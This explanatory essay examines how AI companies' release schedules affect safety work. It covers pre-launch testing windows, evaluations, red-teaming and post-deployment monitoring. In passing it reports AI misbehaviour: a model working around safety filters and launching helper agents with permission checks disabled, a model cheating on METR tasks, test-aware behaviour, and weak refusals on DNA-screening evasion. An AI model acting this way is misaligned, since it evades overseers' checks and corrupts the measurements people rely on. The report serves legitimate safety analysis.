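# How commercial release schedules shape AI safety work

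## What safety work surrounds the release of an AI model?

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind develop large language models, computer programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on their own. The companies sell access to these models and release better ones every few weeks or months. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. Such a model might help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, or act against its users' wishes, so its developer tests it before launch, adds safeguards and publishes a report on the results.

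Some safety work is not tied to a launch. Some staff monitor how people use released models, and others study what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. This work draws on many of the same people and computers as pre-launch testing. How often a company releases new models could therefore affect how much of each kind of work it does.

### One release from start to finish

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 went to the general public with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5.1 went to vetted users with looser safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair is more than 200 pages long. A system card is the report a developer publishes on a model's testing, risks and safeguards. Google calls it a "model card", as in Google DeepMind's dated list, *Model cards*.

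Training has two phases. In pretraining, the model learns from large amounts of text, and in post-training, the developer shapes it into an assistant that behaves as the developer wants. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's knowledge ends in June 2026, so the finished model was at most about three months old at launch. Testers can start before the model is finished, because developers save checkpoints, which are versions of the model from during or after training.

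Anthropic's biology testers mostly used an earlier checkpoint of a "helpful-only" variant, which lacks the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic suspects that some of the scientific weaknesses the testers found were more pronounced in this variant than in the released model, so it is modestly less confident in the assessment. The tested checkpoint can also be weeks old by the time a model is released. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tested the next model in the series, Claude Mythos 5.2. The observations that METR (2026) published on the model's release date, November 9, were from September 23 and concerned an early checkpoint.

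Most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 took place inside Anthropic. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Many run without people. In one, built with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, the model studies RNA sequences with known scores, predicts the scores of others and designs new sequences that should score higher. The model gets two hours of tool use per attempt, or 24 hours in a variant where it also sees reports of earlier attempts. Preparing an evaluation can take much longer than running it. The human results used for comparison in this one come from 57 people whom Dyno has tested since 2018.

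Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools or further training. Poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe, and there is no obvious point at which testers have done enough. For ExploitBench, a test of breaking into the JavaScript engine inside the Chrome browser, Anthropic ran the model once without interruption and once with an automatic prompt to keep trying whenever it stopped early.

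Red-teamers try to get dangerous help from a model or to break its safeguards. Anthropic's experts scored the help they got from Mythos 5.1 from 0 (no better than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it 0, which suggests that scores from a small panel can be noisy. In a separate exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop fungus. Seven of the nine participants who gave a view thought the task impossible without the model.

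That is the participants' guess, since nobody made the comparison. An uplift trial compares a group that has AI help on a dangerous or skilled task with a group that doesn't. Organisers have to recruit both groups and let them work at a realistic pace, which usually takes months. Anthropic lists uplift trials among its methods for Mythos 5.1. But the human-run results in the card are the expert ratings and exercises like the 16-hour one, and the card doesn't describe a group that worked without the model.

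Internal deployment, a company's own use of a model, often begins before the public launch and also serves as a test. Anthropic gave the most weight to its staff's daily experience with Mythos 5.1 when judging that the model could not replace its researchers. Anthropic also monitored this use and found the model working around safety filters and, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, starting helper agents with permission checks switched off. Such evidence takes time to gather. Anthropic rated its evidence on the alignment of Mythos 5.1 (whether the model reliably does what its developer and users intend) as somewhat weaker than its August evidence on Mythos 5, because staff had used the newer model less.

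External evaluators are private or government organisations outside the developer that test its models. The testing window is the period before launch when they have access. The evaluator METR had Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and ran three tasks on it. Most of METR's evidence came from Anthropic, which provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Later that month, METR (2026) also had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5. It described the result as preliminary and did not attempt to assess the model's alignment. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (miclchen), a compilation that an AI model drafted and its publisher spot-checked, reports other windows of three working days to several weeks.

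Developers build safeguards alongside the tests. In Fable 5.1, a probe (a small detector that reads the model's internal activity) screens all traffic and sends anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. When a request is blocked, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it on most interfaces. A developer in a hurry can make such filters broad at launch and refine them afterwards. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's June announcement of the previous version, says the company tuned the filters conservatively to "release the model both safely and quickly", accepting that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. By September Anthropic had reduced the false alarms, though not to the level of its less restricted models.

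The company then decides whether and how to release the model. A safety framework is a company's published rules on which risks it tests for, when it tests, and what it does about the results. Under its framework, Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as able to help someone with basic scientific training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. A company can also release a model in stages. At the US government's request, OpenAI first gave its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) includes a plan to keep testing during the preview and to publish an updated card at general release.

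After a model is released, safety work shifts to post-deployment monitoring, in which developers watch how the model behaves and how people use it, and act on what they find. For example, OpenAI checks GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools for outside customers, which the company says takes significant computing power.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the replacement for Fable 5.1 ten weeks after Fable 5.1's launch. METR's observations on the replacement date from three weeks after that launch, so testing for the next release had begun while Fable 5.1 was still new. A model's flagship life, the time it remains its maker's leading model, ends when a successor comes out, but its service life lasts until the maker stops offering it. Older models can remain in heavy use between those two points. Opus 4.8, for example,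 answered the requests that Fable 5.1's filters caught and ran Anthropic's main offline system for monitoring other models.

### Work with a deadline and work without one

| Kind of work | Usual duration | Does it have to finish before launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Hours to run | Yes, for the tests behind the launch decision |
| Expert red-teaming | Days to weeks | Mostly, though some continues afterwards |
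| Uplift trials | Months | Only if the company wants the result for its launch decision |
| Interpretability studies | Weeks to years | No, apart from quick checks with existing tools |
| Post-deployment monitoring | As long as the model is in use | No, most of it can only start at launch |

Money can speed up only some of this work. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time to search automatically for jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. That search would take one chip about 80 years, but several thousand chips could finish it in about a week. Money can't do the same for a trial in which people have to learn a laboratory technique, because adding participants makes the result more precise without making anyone learn faster.

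Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as opposed to what it outputs, includes both work done for a release and research that is not tied to one. Anthropic uses interpretability tools before launch to look for signs that a model knows it is in a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure for Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator with these tools goes through each test transcript and a judge model scores how far awareness of the test shaped what the model did. The share of transcripts with a high score was 43%, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema argues that the system card mostly lacks estimates of how that awareness changes the model's behaviour, in which direction or by how much. Scoring transcripts fits into a release, but finding out what the scores imply for behaviour outside the test is a research project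 that doesn't have to be finished for the model to launch.

Some pre-launch safety tests are possible only because the developer kept records of how people used an earlier model. OpenAI forecasts how a new model will behave by taking real conversations with its predecessor and having the new model rewrite the last reply. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, OpenAI predicted about 8.6 violations of its harassment policy per 100,000 replies.

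Some slow work also already has its own schedule. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the company's models together and isn't tied to a launch. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two risk assessment exercises, from February to March and from August to October 2026, separately from its reports on individual models. So the complaint about release schedules has to be about how much slow work happens, not whether any happens.

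### The claim and its rivals

The claim is that companies with frequent launches do more of the safety work that must finish before a launch, and less of the work that has no deadline, than they would on a slower schedule. A plausible reason is that someone has to sign off the tests by a set date, whereas a study of the model's internals can be postponed repeatedly.

Frequent releases may also reduce safety testing for a reason other than lack of time. Anthropic reserves the right to omit uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. This seems sensible for any single model. But when launches are frequent, each step is smaller, so every model in a series could look too much like the last one to justify a trial of several months, even though capabilities grow a lot over the whole series. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator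 who reviews most system cards, raised a related worry in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* about that model's biology tests, which again gave participants 16 hours. Mowshowitz agreed that the latest small improvement had probably not crossed the threshold, but doubted that the method would give advance warning of the model that does.

Following one company over time could show whether release schedules shape safety work, by revealing whether testing windows shrink or long studies become rarer as its launches move closer together. This would be better evidence than showing that companies do a lot of pre-launch testing and rather little long-term study, which would not establish the claim. Reports from testers who left something out for lack of time would also count, as would reports from staff who moved off a slow project to help with a launch. Postponed launches are especially informative, because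 if slow work picks up during the delay, the schedule was probably holding it back.

Several other explanations predict much the same pattern. One is that testing methods are immature, and the evidence for this is already substantial. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated so often that the estimate depended on how the testers treated the cheating. The estimate was about 11 hours if they counted those attempts as failures, 71 if they discarded them and more than 270 if they counted them as successes. METR regards none of these as a robust measurement, and another month with the same tasks would hardly have helped. The Decoder reports that METR's measurements become unreliable above 16 hours and that its methods for longer tasks are still in development.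 METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, could not find the upper limit of the model's ability, and concluded that it would need to build more hard tasks to find it by testing alone. Release schedules may still be partly to blame, because harder tasks are slow to build and evaluators who are always preparing for the next launch have less time to build them.

The effect of a staff shortage is harder to separate from that of the release schedule. If only a handful of people can run a good biology exercise, long studies will be scarce however often the company releases models, and hiring would help more than delaying releases. But those same people would have more time for each study if they had to prepare for two launches a year instead of six. Each problem worsens the effect of the other, so a company could truthfully cite either as the reason it runs few long studies.

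Secrecy limits what outsiders can observe. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. METR also argues that a traditional pre-launch evaluation can't establish whether models are merely learning to evade a company's monitoring, because that requires deep access to internal systems. A longer testing window without such access would leave the question open. Anthropic redacts many of its measures of how much AI is speeding up its own research. Companies may well be doing long-term work that nobody outside has seen, so the lack of a public record is only weak evidence that they are doing little.

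The last alternative to the schedule explanation is that a company gives this work low priority. It might spend little on monitoring or interpretability because it expects little benefit from them, and would still do so with a full year between launches. We can distinguish the two explanations when a company slows its releases. If the extra months go to making the next model more capable and the long studies stay as they were, the release schedule was never the main constraint.

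## How often do companies release models, and how long do they keep them?

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each typically released a model every three to four weeks, or every ten to thirteen weeks counting only their top models. The top models are for the hardest work, and each company also sells smaller ones that are faster and cheaper. By choosing which models to count, someone can argue either that the release schedule leaves time for slow research or that it doesn't.

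### Release intervals

In this section, a major release is one that put a new general-purpose model at the top of its maker's range. The release date is the first day developers generally could use the model through the company's API (the service that lets outside software send requests to a model), even if the company still called it a preview. The finished version of a preview doesn't count as a separate release, and neither does an update under the same name.

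| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 (Mar 14), GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 6) | Claude 1, 2 and 2.1 (no dates) | Gemini 1.0 Pro (Dec 13) |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (May 13), o1-preview (Sep 12) | Claude 3 Opus (Feb 29), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Jun 20) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Apr 9) |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 (Feb 27), o3 (Apr 16), GPT-5 (Aug 7), GPT-5.1 (Nov 13), GPT-5.2 (Dec 11) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Feb 19), Opus 4 (May 14), Opus 4.1 (Aug 5), Opus 4.5 (Nov 1) | Gemini 2.0 Pro (Feb 5), 2.5 Pro (Mar 25), 3 Pro (Nov 18) |
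| 2026 | GPT-5.4 (Mar 5), GPT-5.5 (Apr 24), GPT-5.6 Sol (Jul 9), GPT-6 Astra (Sep 3), GPT-6.2 Astra (mid-Nov) | Opus 4.6 (Feb 5), Opus 4.7 (Apr 16), Opus 4.8 (May 28), Fable 5 (Jun 9), Fable 5.1 (Sep 1), Fable 5.2 (Nov 9) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Feb 19), 4 Argon (Oct 13), 4 Carbon (Nov 10) |

Most of the OpenAI dates come from OpenAI's *Changelog*, and the 2023 ones come from the dates in the models' names. The Google dates come from Google's release notes and, for November 2026, from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes them. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the earliest date on which the company might retire each current model, which is one year after launch. For older Anthropic models, the only source is the date in the name, which can be earlier than the launch. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, has October 1, 2025 in its name, but its earliest retirement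 date implies an October 15 launch. Anthropic's dates for 2024 and 2025 could therefore be a few weeks early.

The next table shows the median number of weeks between releases. Each interval counts toward the year it ended. The "all" columns also include smaller general-purpose models, but leave out models made only for images, speech, coding, security or robotics, and the versions OpenAI tunes for ChatGPT. Models that came out on the same day count as one release.

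| Year | OpenAI, major | OpenAI, all | Anthropic, major | Anthropic, all | Google, major | Google, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 34 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2024 | 22 | 9 | 16 | 15 | 17 | 15 |
| 2025 | 14 | 7 | 12 | 10 | 34 | 7 |
| 2026 | about 10 | 4 | 10 | 3 | 13 | 4 |

OpenAI and Anthropic have sped up whether or not smaller models are counted. Google's speedup is clear only when they are included, because it releases so few major models that the median interval between them varies widely. Its 2026 median for major models is 13 weeks, based on three intervals of 4, 13 and 34 weeks. Some of the other medians for major models are based on a single interval, so I wouldn't read much into a difference of two or three weeks between companies.

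Deciding which releases count as major takes some judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was in Anthropic's middle tier but was newer than the top model at the time. Counting it as major would leave Anthropic's 2025 median unchanged at 12 weeks. But counting Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released on November 18, 2026, would cut Google's 2026 median from 13 weeks to 9.

Neon was Google's "fourth model in just seven weeks", according to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Argon became generally available on October 13, Carbon on November 10, Hydrogen on November 12 and Neon on November 18, a span of 36 days, so the seven weeks may include a period of limited access. The flagship changed only once in those weeks, from Argon to Carbon. Willison, a software developer and blogger,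 reproduced a Google slide that presents Carbon, Neon and Hydrogen as a family, with Carbon for the longest and hardest projects, Neon for deep reasoning at a lower price, and Hydrogen for speed. Neon scored one point higher than Carbon on Artificial Analysis's index and cost about 17% less per task.

Earlier in the year, Google had the opposite pattern. In *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, Shao (2026) reported that the company was releasing its small Flash models at a record pace while its flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late. Google had expected to release the flagship in June but discarded internal candidates that did not improve enough on Flash. Between Gemini 3.1 Pro in February and Argon in October, Google released six smaller models but no new top model, so a count of only major releases shows a 34-week gap.

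Safety staff were probably still busy during this period. Google DeepMind published a separate model card for each of the four Flash models, so each launch brought at least some work with a deadline. Smaller models should count if the concern is how often launches interrupt people. The intervals between major releases are more relevant to whether researchers get long enough with the most capable model, but they can mislead when a cheap model overtakes the flagship. By September, for example, the latest Flash model was Google's best performer on Artificial Analysis's index, ahead of the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

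Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, measure the pace by how often a company's best score on an AI test rises. They needed a realistic delay for the paper's main work, a simulation of how test design affects companies. In test scores from 2023 to 2026, the median time between rises was 2.57 months (about 11 weeks) for OpenAI, 2.88 months (about 13 weeks) for Anthropic and 3.58 months (about 16 weeks) for Google. The median intervals between the companies' major releases from 2024 to 2026 are similar, at 11, 12 and 17 weeks.

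The agreement is reassuring, but Dave and colleagues counted company records on tests rather than releases. Their data omit new models that set no company record and give a small model that sets one as much weight as a flagship. One launch can also set company records on many tests at once. The company figures pool several years, which hides the acceleration, and don't measure how long a model remains the flagship or stays on sale.

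### Flagship lives and service lives

A model's flagship life lasts from its release until its maker's next major release, and its service life is usually much longer. The table below compares the two for six models no longer available through their makers' standard APIs. The dates come from the release notes above, Anthropic's retirement list and OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

| Model | Released | Withdrawn | Flagship life (weeks) | Service life (weeks) |
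|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | Mar 14, 2023 | Mar 26, 2026 | 34 | 158 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Feb 29, 2024 | Jan 5, 2026 | 16 | 97 |
| GPT-4.5 preview | Feb 27, 2025 | Jul 14, 2025 | 7 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 14, 2025 | Jun 15, 2026 | 12 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Jun 17, 2025 | Dec 1, 2026 | 22 | 76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro preview | Nov 18, 2025 | Mar 9, 2026 | 13 | 16 |

The row for Gemini 2.5 Pro starts at general availability. Counting from its first public preview in March 2025 adds 12 weeks to both figures. The two models that never left preview lasted 20 weeks or less, while the other four stayed in service for 57 to 158 weeks, roughly three to six times as long as they were flagships. The ratio is higher for GPT-5.1, which was OpenAI's flagship for four weeks and is scheduled to shut down on April 1, 2027, after 72 weeks in service.

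Google has recently started withdrawing models much sooner. It replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash after eight weeks and will replace Gemini 4 Argon on December 15, 2026, nine weeks after general availability. In both cases, Google reroutes requests for the old model to a newer one. A researcher who misses the announcement could have results from two different models under one name.

The companies also differ in how much warning they give. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for public models. OpenAI promises at least six months for most generally available ones, although it announced the end of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months ahead. Google gave 29 days' notice that it would reroute Gemini 2.5 Pro, and two weeks' notice for Argon. It had also restricted the Gemini 2.5 models to existing users on September 18, so 2.5 Pro was available for 65 weeks instead of 76 to researchers who had never used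 it.

Retirement doesn't always end access completely. Anthropic has kept Claude 3 Opus available to paying subscribers of its chat service, and OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown. Downloadable models are never fully retired, because the developer can't recall the copies and people can keep running them after it stops hosting the model. According to Google's *Gemma 4* announcement, developers have downloaded its Gemma models more than 400 million times.

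Frequent releases can shorten how long a model stays available, as well as how long it remains the company's flagship. Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones and acknowledges that researchers lose access as a result. But a company with enough computing capacity could release a new flagship every ten weeks and still keep each one available for years.

### How much of a model's life can a study inform?

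Suppose a study takes T weeks from a model's release to its published result, and the model's life is L weeks. When the result arrives, L − T weeks remain. The share of the model's life that the result can inform is therefore

(L − T) / L, or zero if T is greater than L.

Half a year is a reasonable value of T for an academic study. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI capabilities, assumes 180 days between testing and publication when a paper doesn't give the date of its tests, and also tries values from zero to 365 days. The 180 days don't include any time between the model's release and the tests, so half a year may be a little short.

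Claude Fable 5 was Anthropic's flagship for 12 weeks, from June 9 to September 1, 2026. A 26-week study that began at its launch would finish on December 8, too late for anyone to use the results while the model was the flagship. By then, Anthropic had replaced its flagship twice. If a model stayed in service for 75 weeks, about as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same study would leave 49 weeks to use the results, or about 65% of the model's service life.

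| Length of study (T) | Share of a 12-week life | Share of a 75-week life |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 83% | 97% |
| 6 weeks | 50% | 92% |
| 13 weeks | 0% | 83% |
| 26 weeks | 0% | 65% |
| 52 weeks | 0% | 31% |

The choice of L matters little for a two-week test, but for a six-month study it determines whether the work looks useless or worthwhile, and which changes would help. If L is 12 weeks, cutting the study from 26 weeks to 17 doesn't help, and neither does doubling the time between flagships to 24 weeks, because the study still ends after the next flagship is released. The company would have to keep each flagship for a year for the results of a 26-week study to apply to half of the model's time as flagship. If L is 75 weeks, cutting the study to 17 weeks raises the share of L left after the study ends from 65% to 77%.

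The right L depends on who will use the result. A government that wants to know what the most capable model can currently do needs an answer within the flagship life. A company deciding whether to strengthen the safeguards on a model that customers still use can act on the result at any time in its service life. For GPT-5.1, the result of the 26-week study would be available for none of the four weeks as flagship but for 64% of the planned 72 weeks in service. With a downloadable model, L has no fixed end, so the share approaches 100% the longer people keep using it. Some findings may also apply to later models, and for those the life of any one model is too short a measure.

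A result's age in weeks is also an imperfect measure of how out of date it is. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) separates calendar distance, the number of days since a model's release, from generational distance, which is how many successors have appeared since testing and how big a step each one was. OpenAI released three newer flagships within 200 days of releasing GPT-5.1, while Google released no new Pro model in the 200 days after Gemini 3.1 Pro. Results of the same age could therefore be several generations behind for OpenAI but still describe Google's top model.

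The formula gives every week equal weight, which probably makes slow studies look more useful than they are, since a model may have far fewer users late in its service life. On the other hand, it assumes that testing starts at release, and a tester who gets an early checkpoint can finish sooner. Neither correction would change the result for a six-month study of a model like Argon. With a service life of nine weeks, the share is zero whichever L one picks, so the more favourable figure of 65% holds only while companies keep old models available for a year or more.

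## How long do testers get before a launch?

Since 2024, external evaluators whose testing dates are published have mostly had between a few days and four weeks to test a model before launch. By comparison, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it launched GPT-4 in 2023. But some evaluators now get more time than they did in 2024, even though releases have sped up.

A testing window can mean the time between the evaluator's first access and the launch, or only the time the evaluator spends testing. For a launch decision, it also matters how long the evaluator has the final version, which includes the checkpoint customers will use and the safeguards around it.

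A tester may get access to a model weeks before launch but have much less time to test it, or to test the version meant for release. According to the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, it got access to that OpenAI model on October 26, 22 days before the release on November 17. It delivered preliminary findings after four days and a final report after 18. On November 6, OpenAI supplied the versions it intended to launch, so SecureBio had them for the last seven of those 18 days. SecureBio also got access to two GPT-5.5 checkpoints on April 2, 2026, 22 days before developers could first use that model on April 24. That access lasted eight days and ended on April 9, more than two weeks before the release.

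Testers given the same amount of time before a launch can do different amounts of work. Google DeepMind gave outside groups "a number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024. Some groups worked on it full time, and others worked on it one to three days a week.

### The documented windows

Most of the rows below come from miclchen's compilation, which covers launches up to April 2026. Its AI-drafted entries need checking against other sources. METR confirms that it received GPT-5 four weeks before release, and SecureBio confirms the GPT-5.5 dates. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also reports a window of less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The later rows come from the developers and evaluators. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.

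| Model and launch | Tester | First access before launch | Time testing | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Mar 2023 | Outside experts | Up to 7 months | – | – |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | About 10 weeks | – | Various checkpoints |
| o1-preview, Sep 2024 | METR | 9 days | 6 days | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Feb 2025 | METR | – | About 1 week | – |
| GPT-4.5, Feb 2025 | METR | – | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint |
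| o3, Apr 2025 | METR | – | About 3 weeks | – |
| GPT-5, Aug 2025 | METR | 4 weeks | 3 weeks | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sep 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days | Under a week | Early checkpoint |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Nov 2025 | METR | – | 2 weeks | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | UK AISI | 11 days | 8 days | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | UK AISI | – | 3 working days | – |
| GPT-5.5, Apr 2026 | SecureBio | 22 days | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints |
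| GPT-5.6 Sol, Jul 2026 | Four private red teams | 36 days | Over a month | – |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, Sep 2026 | METR | – | 10 business days | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Sep 2026 | METR | – | 10 business days | – |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, Nov 2026 | METR | At least 47 days | – | Early checkpoint |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Nov 2026 | SecureBio | 22 days | 18 days | Launch candidate for the last 7 days |

A dash means the sources used here give no figure. Where they give only the length of access, the table lists that as testing time, although the evaluator may have worked on fewer days. The GPT-4 figure is measured from the start of recruitment, so individual experts may have had the model for much less time. The Opus 4.5 entry uses the November 24 launch date, about three weeks after the date in the model's name.

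OpenAI reported that METR's work on o3 took 15 days, while METR gave the figure as three weeks. The two agree if OpenAI was counting working days.

Testing time can differ considerably between models and between testers of the same model. METR had o1-mini for 12 days but the larger o1-preview for only six, although OpenAI launched both on the same day. For Opus 4.6, UK AISI had three working days and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had a week. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first checkpoint 12 days before Opus 4.6 launched and declined to give a formal assessment.

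The least is known about how long evaluators have the final version. METR had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, along with a helpful-only variant and the model's unedited reasoning. In other cases, evaluators tested an earlier version. This may matter little for a test of how much biology a model knows, since that probably won't change much in the last few weeks. It may matter more for tests of safeguards, which can change a lot in that time.

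SecureBio found such a change in GPT-6.2 Astra when it tested whether the model would help get past the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. With OpenAI's external biology filters switched off, the first variant refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had blocked all the requests throughout, so the filters were stopping requests that the model itself failed to refuse. The model's own refusals still matter because jailbreaks can get past the filters and OpenAI can switch the filters off for vetted customers.

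If SecureBio's access had ended after eight days, as it did with GPT-5.5, SecureBio would still have found the gap but could not have checked the repair. UK AISI was in roughly that position with GPT-5.5. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, UK AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many different requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its outside red-teamers had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified serious cyber jailbreaks. UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration, so it couldn't confirm that the launched version was safe.

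### Reports of rushed testing at OpenAI

The first prominent complaint about a compressed schedule concerned GPT-4o. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressured to finish a new set of tests for catastrophic risks in about a week so that the model could launch in May. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

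GPT-4o's outside red-teamers started in early March, about ten weeks before the launch, and continued until late June. OpenAI spread their work over several checkpoints, while its own staff had to do the catastrophic-risk tests shortly before the launch. The outsiders' long testing period therefore doesn't show that OpenAI had enough time for the tests that informed its decision to launch.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers, citing eight people familiar with the process. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers had days for o3. People involved said the testing was less thorough and had too few resources, and they attributed the hurry to competition with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests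 in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers got less than a week. One current tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

The complaints were also about how the models were tested. OpenAI had committed to building custom versions of its models to check for misuse, such as help with biological weapons. This requires fine-tuning (further training on specialised data), outside experts and a lot of preparation. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI had done it only with older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, for example, mentioned that GPT-4o could solve one biological task after fine-tuning but gave no fine-tuning results for newer models. A former technical employee also objected to testing checkpoints that OpenAI went on to develop further.

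OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no standard required fine-tuning tests, and said it followed best practices and was open about its methods.

The point about automation is reasonable, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about fine-tuning, where the slow part is preparing the data and finding experts. SecureBio's later result shows how much refusals can differ between pre-release variants of one model. That result came from a different model 19 months later, so it doesn't prove OpenAI wrong about o3, but it is a reason to want evidence that a checkpoint's safeguards match those at launch.

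Comparing six months with a few days also overstates the change. METR's work on o3 took about three weeks, so at least one outside group had more than a few days. The experts who tested GPT-4 were exploring a new kind of product, for which few tests existed. A fairer comparison would cover the same evaluator and developer over several launches.

### Have the windows shrunk?

METR had six days to test OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 and seven for GPT-4.5 in February 2025, then about three weeks each for o3 and GPT-5, and two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Its time with Anthropic's models rose from about one week for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to two working weeks for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. SecureBio's time with OpenAI's models rose from eight days for GPT-5.5 to 18 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

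METR's testing windows grew in this small sample, even though the typical interval between OpenAI's major releases shrank by more than half over the same period. This suggests that a shorter interval doesn't automatically mean less time for outside testers.

UK AISI's access to Anthropic's models seems to have shrunk while METR's grew. UK AISI received Sonnet 4.5 a week before launch in September 2025, tested Opus 4.5 for eight days that November, and had three working days with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports in September that neither company would give the institute its new model, which was Anthropic's second such refusal within a month. Anthropic's choice of whom to work with is a more likely reason than a faster release schedule, which doesn't explain why the two evaluators' access moved in opposite directions.

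A longer window can coincide with less independent testing, as when METR relied mostly on Anthropic's own evidence for Mythos 5.1. Tests have also become longer, because a model that can work on its own for a day has to be tested on tasks that take a day. An evaluator given two weeks in 2026 may therefore have no more spare time than one given a week in early 2025.

Gaps in the record make any trend less certain. miclchen included only launches with a published or approximate duration and warned that many models had outside tests with no reported duration. Google has only one entry, which gives no exact number of weeks, so the record can't show whether Google's testing periods have changed.

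Selective disclosure could distort the trend. Suppose a company gives five outside groups 3, 5, 8, 15 and 28 days for testing every year. If only the group with 28 days publishes its dates in 2023, and only the group with 3 days does so in 2026, the public record shows a fall of almost 90%, even though the median stayed at 8 days. Selective disclosure could also push the trend upward if companies stopped publishing short windows after bad press. We can't tell from the published figures which effect is stronger.

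An evaluator that gets no access usually doesn't appear in a compilation like miclchen's, since there is no test to describe, so refusals like those Kelly describes are especially easy to miss. Confidentiality agreements can also limit what evaluators publish. METR notes that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on non-public information. Government testing is also hard to follow. In September 2026, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the US government had not released the voluntary testing framework it had finalised in August.

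### Two launches that waited

OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 with the US government for about a month when it announced the model on June 26, 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited access to about 20 government-approved companies. It delayed the general release until July 9.

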